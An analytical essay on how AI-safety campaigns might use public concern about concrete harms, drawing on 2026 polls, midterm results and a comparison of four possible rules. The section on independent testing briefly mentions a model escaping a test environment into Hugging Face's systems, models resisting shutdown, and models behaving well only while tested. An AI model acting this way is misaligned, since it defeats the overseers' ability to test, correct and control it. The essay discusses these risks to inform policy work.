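Support for stopping AI development is less certain. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about two-thirds of voters backed a bill that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. But CBS News summarised its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. People may understand a "pause" as a form of slowing down, or the ban may have been more popular than the pause. We can't tell which from a single figure for the whole bill.

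In a summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much. Among Republicans, the figures were 58% and 9%.

### Low salience

Even if majorities already want rules on AI, a campaign still needs a more moving message because people want other things more. AI has low salience, the term political scientists use for how important an issue is to people compared with other public issues.

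Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

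Since 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% did so without listing AI as a top issue, about 2% both expected extinction and listed AI. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (about 4 in 73). People who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue, though rounding makes the exact gap uncertain.

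This is discouraging for campaigns that hope to raise AI's importance to voters just by convincing them of the danger. It is no more encouraging for campaigns that lead with concrete harms. The other 73% of voters must have included many who feared for jobs or hated deepfakes, and hardly any of them listed AI either.

Other polls from 2026 put AI well below the leading issues, though the figures depend heavily on the question. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports what voters told the Pew Research Center they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks answers to an open question about the country's main problem. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) includes an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults.

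| Source | Date | Question | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May to June 2026 | Top two issues | 6% | – |
| Daniller and colleagues | July 2026 | One issue for candidates to discuss, in own words | Not among answers that reached 4% | Economy (29%) |
| Gallup | To September 2026 | Most important problem, in own words | 1% (computers and technology) | Government (26%) |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | October 2026 | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy (85%) |

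The gap between 1% and 35% probably comes mostly from how the questions were asked, since AP-NORC's respondents could call several issues important, while Gallup's had to bring up AI themselves.

Some people who worry about AI may also answer "the economy" when a pollster asks for the country's biggest problem. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters see AI and the cost of living as parts of the same threat. An accountant who expects software to take her job, for example, might well give that answer. This helps the case for leading with jobs, since that message connects AI to the issue voters already care about most. But the same message may also lead voters to ask for income protection instead of safer AI.

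### The 2026 midterm elections

The midterms made data centres an election issue, but AI as a whole ranked well below the main issues. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Shortly before the vote, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest. On election day, PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

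Data centres mattered more to voters than the congressional staff might have expected. EconoTimes reports that in Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. After the election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed having one built in their community. But people can oppose a local data centre and still base their vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

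None of these polls asked the same question before and after the campaign, so the size of any change is unknown. Blue Rose had found that AI was climbing faster than any other issue in the year to March, from a very low position. The results are consistent with a continued rise, but they don't show that AI in general decided many votes.

Neither party seems to have won the public over on AI yet. In July, 51% of adults told Pew they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share among the 12 policy areas listed by Daniller and colleagues. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. Fortune likewise reported little confidence in either party to manage AI. Campaigners could still build support in both parties, though they would have to persuade voters who haven't thought much about the subject.

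When few voters follow an issue, the groups already paying attention to it have an advantage. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the US government later did, and reported in 2014 that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect once they accounted for those of wealthy people and organised interests. Other political scientists dispute the size of this gap in influence, partly because rich and average citizens usually want the same thing. AI companies and their investors can afford lobbyists, and a fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million to spend on elections. The best argument for leading with concrete harms is that such money is most useful to lobbyists when an issue is technical and few voters are watching, and harms such as a child's death or a stolen pension draw voters' attention.

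### What four rules would do

Pressure over concrete harms may also reduce the risk of losing control, depending on the rules it produces. Four possible rules have very different effects.

| Rule | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on deepfakes | Some, mostly on people who obey the law | Almost none |
| Liability for AI-enabled fraud | Strong for fraud | Little, unless it also covers harm an AI does by itself |
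| Independent testing of models | Strong, if testers look for dangerous help to users | Strong, if testers look for disobedience early enough |
| Pause in training | Limits future tools but leaves existing ones | Strong while it lasts |

A labelling law would require makers of AI video and audio tools to mark their output. This would help a voter recognise a satirical clip that has lost its context. But a scammer who clones a child's voice would use a tool without labels, or remove the label. The law also would not make it easier to stop an AI system that copied itself to another company's computers.

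Under fraud liability, the bank that sent the money or the company whose software cloned the voice might have to pay instead of the victim. Either would have a reason to check suspicious calls and payments. A law written only for fraud wouldn't apply to an AI agent that wrecks a hospital's records with no criminal involved, though legislators could extend it to any serious harm caused by a developer's system.

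Even a broad liability law works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. If a company worth $100 billion built an AI that did $10 trillion in damage, the company would bear at most 1% of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to prevent the accident.

Independent testers could check for both misuse and loss of control with the same staff and the same access to models. One team might test whether a model helps an amateur make a virus, while another tests whether it resists being switched off. Timing matters more for the second team, because a company can keep a model from criminals until the tests are finished, but a model can escape before anyone outside the company has used it. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems got out of a test environment, so tests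 required only before public release might have come too late. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

A pause would stop developers from training more capable systems, which is why groups that fear extinction favour it. It would do least about the worries that rank highest in polls, because scammers would keep their current voice-cloning software and employers could go on replacing staff with existing models.

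So a campaign that leads with deepfakes can most easily win a labelling law, the rule that does least to keep AI under control. An angry public can demand that politicians do something about fake videos, and a labelling law would meet that demand. Winning a requirement for independent testing as well would take experts who know what to ask for and supporters who stay interested after the first law passes.

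Supporters of the concrete approach answer that laws can be extended after they pass. In Britain, public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online, helped to bring about the Online Safety Act. Ministers have since added new offences and duties to it, and Parliament rejected a repeal even after more than half a million people signed a petition for one. A law with a sympathetic cause behind it can therefore survive and expand, but this one has expanded mostly to other kinds of harmful content and to new services that carry it. Nobody has used it to limit how capable an AI system may become, which would be a much larger extension.

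A law can also cover both kinds of danger from the start. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines those risks to include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons and, separately, a model evading its developer's control. Campaigners who want one law to cover both dangers probably have a better chance by writing both into it than by hoping lawmakers will later expand a law on deepfakes.

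### Access or construction

Another drawback of leading with misuse is that it suggests a particular remedy, keeping powerful AI away from criminals. Governments could require companies to check their customers, guard their models against theft and stop publishing models for anyone to download. A company could do all of this while building more powerful systems every year. Who else can use a system matters less to people who fear loss of control, because they worry that the company's own engineers may be unable to handle it.

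The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has used this message. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall, the network's president of government affairs, who said that powerful AI "cannot fall into the wrong hands" and called for legislation. In the battleground Senate races it covers, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. That concern could support strict limits on development, but the warning about "the wrong hands" could equally be used to argue that the country must build the most powerful AI before a rival does.

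Measures against misuse can still help prevent loss of control. Strong security around a model makes it harder to steal and may also make it harder for the model to escape. Most people who put misuse first also backed independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac University Poll survey, so many of them would go further than restricting access. The misuse message tends to favour restricting access, but a campaign that uses it can call for other measures too.

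Companies could exploit the same tendency. A licensing scheme that lets only a few approved firms run powerful models would keep out some criminals, but also those firms' competitors. Critics of the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887 to regulate American railways, say the railways ended up using it against their rivals. An international halt could carry a similar danger if it included an exemption for "safety research" that favoured the companies already in the lead. But a misuse campaign that asks for tighter access gives companies a more convenient starting point.

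### Honesty and the cost of a hidden aim

Campaigns can lead with concrete harms without being dishonest. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to begin with shared values and real incidents, such as deepfake frauds and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, and then to explain why more capable systems could be far more dangerous. The guide doesn't recommend hiding the risk of extinction, since it prefers the term "human extinction" to "existential risk" because it is plainer.

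The guide's advice on listening is more doubtful. It suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about people losing meaningful control over their lives, which it links to the wider loss of human control. That is sometimes true, but a cashier who fears for her job may just be thinking about next month's rent. If a campaigner treats her fear as an early form of concern about superintelligence, she has reason to feel that he wasn't listening.

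Leading with concrete harms becomes a problem when a campaign conceals what it wants. For example, a group might collect parents' signatures on a petition about chatbots, then tell ministers that 200,000 people support a pause in AI training. Parents who found out would be right to feel used, and the next petition would get less support even if it were honest. A simple test is whether the campaign could publish its internal strategy without losing its supporters.

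A campaign may lose little by being open about both its aims. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction didn't make readers noticeably less worried about immediate harms, so a petition on deepfakes could probably mention loss of control without weakening concern about deepfakes. That finding doesn't show whether people would still sign the petition. Nobody appears to have compared trust in a campaign that states both aims with trust in one that reveals the second aim later.

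PauseAI Australia's director estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The chapter accepts them but keeps extinction as its main message to politicians and journalists, and steers conversations about data centres back to it. This is honest about the group's purpose, but members who joined because of data centres may feel that no one is representing their concerns.

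Leading with jobs could also make Republicans trust a campaign less. The tests that found economic messages about AI persuasive measured how much those messages helped Democrats. If safety rules come to look like part of the Democrats' economic programme, Republicans who now want more regulation may start to oppose it, and a law would then be at risk whenever control of government changed.

### Present harms for their own sake

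Some critics would reject this argument because it treats present harms as a means to something else. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models criticized an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI training. They said it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. On their view, people should campaign against these wrongs because they are happening, whether or not ending them would help prevent extinction.

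Groups that fear extinction can reply that a danger to everyone's life deserves attention even if it is uncertain. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The critics can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or a millionth of that, whereas the workers and their wages are known. The public's ranking shows which view is more popular, and the message experiments show which is easier to campaign on, but neither can settle which is right.

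The two sides could still campaign together for independent testing or broad liability, but the alliance would come under strain if a government offered only part of what they wanted. Suppose ministers agreed to test the most powerful models for loss of control if the campaign dropped its demand for compensation for displaced workers. People who had joined mainly to prevent extinction would be tempted to accept, which would leave the workers whose stories the campaign had used with nothing. The workers might likewise accept compensation without the tests. Allies who expect such an offer would do well to agree publicly beforehand which demands they won't give up.
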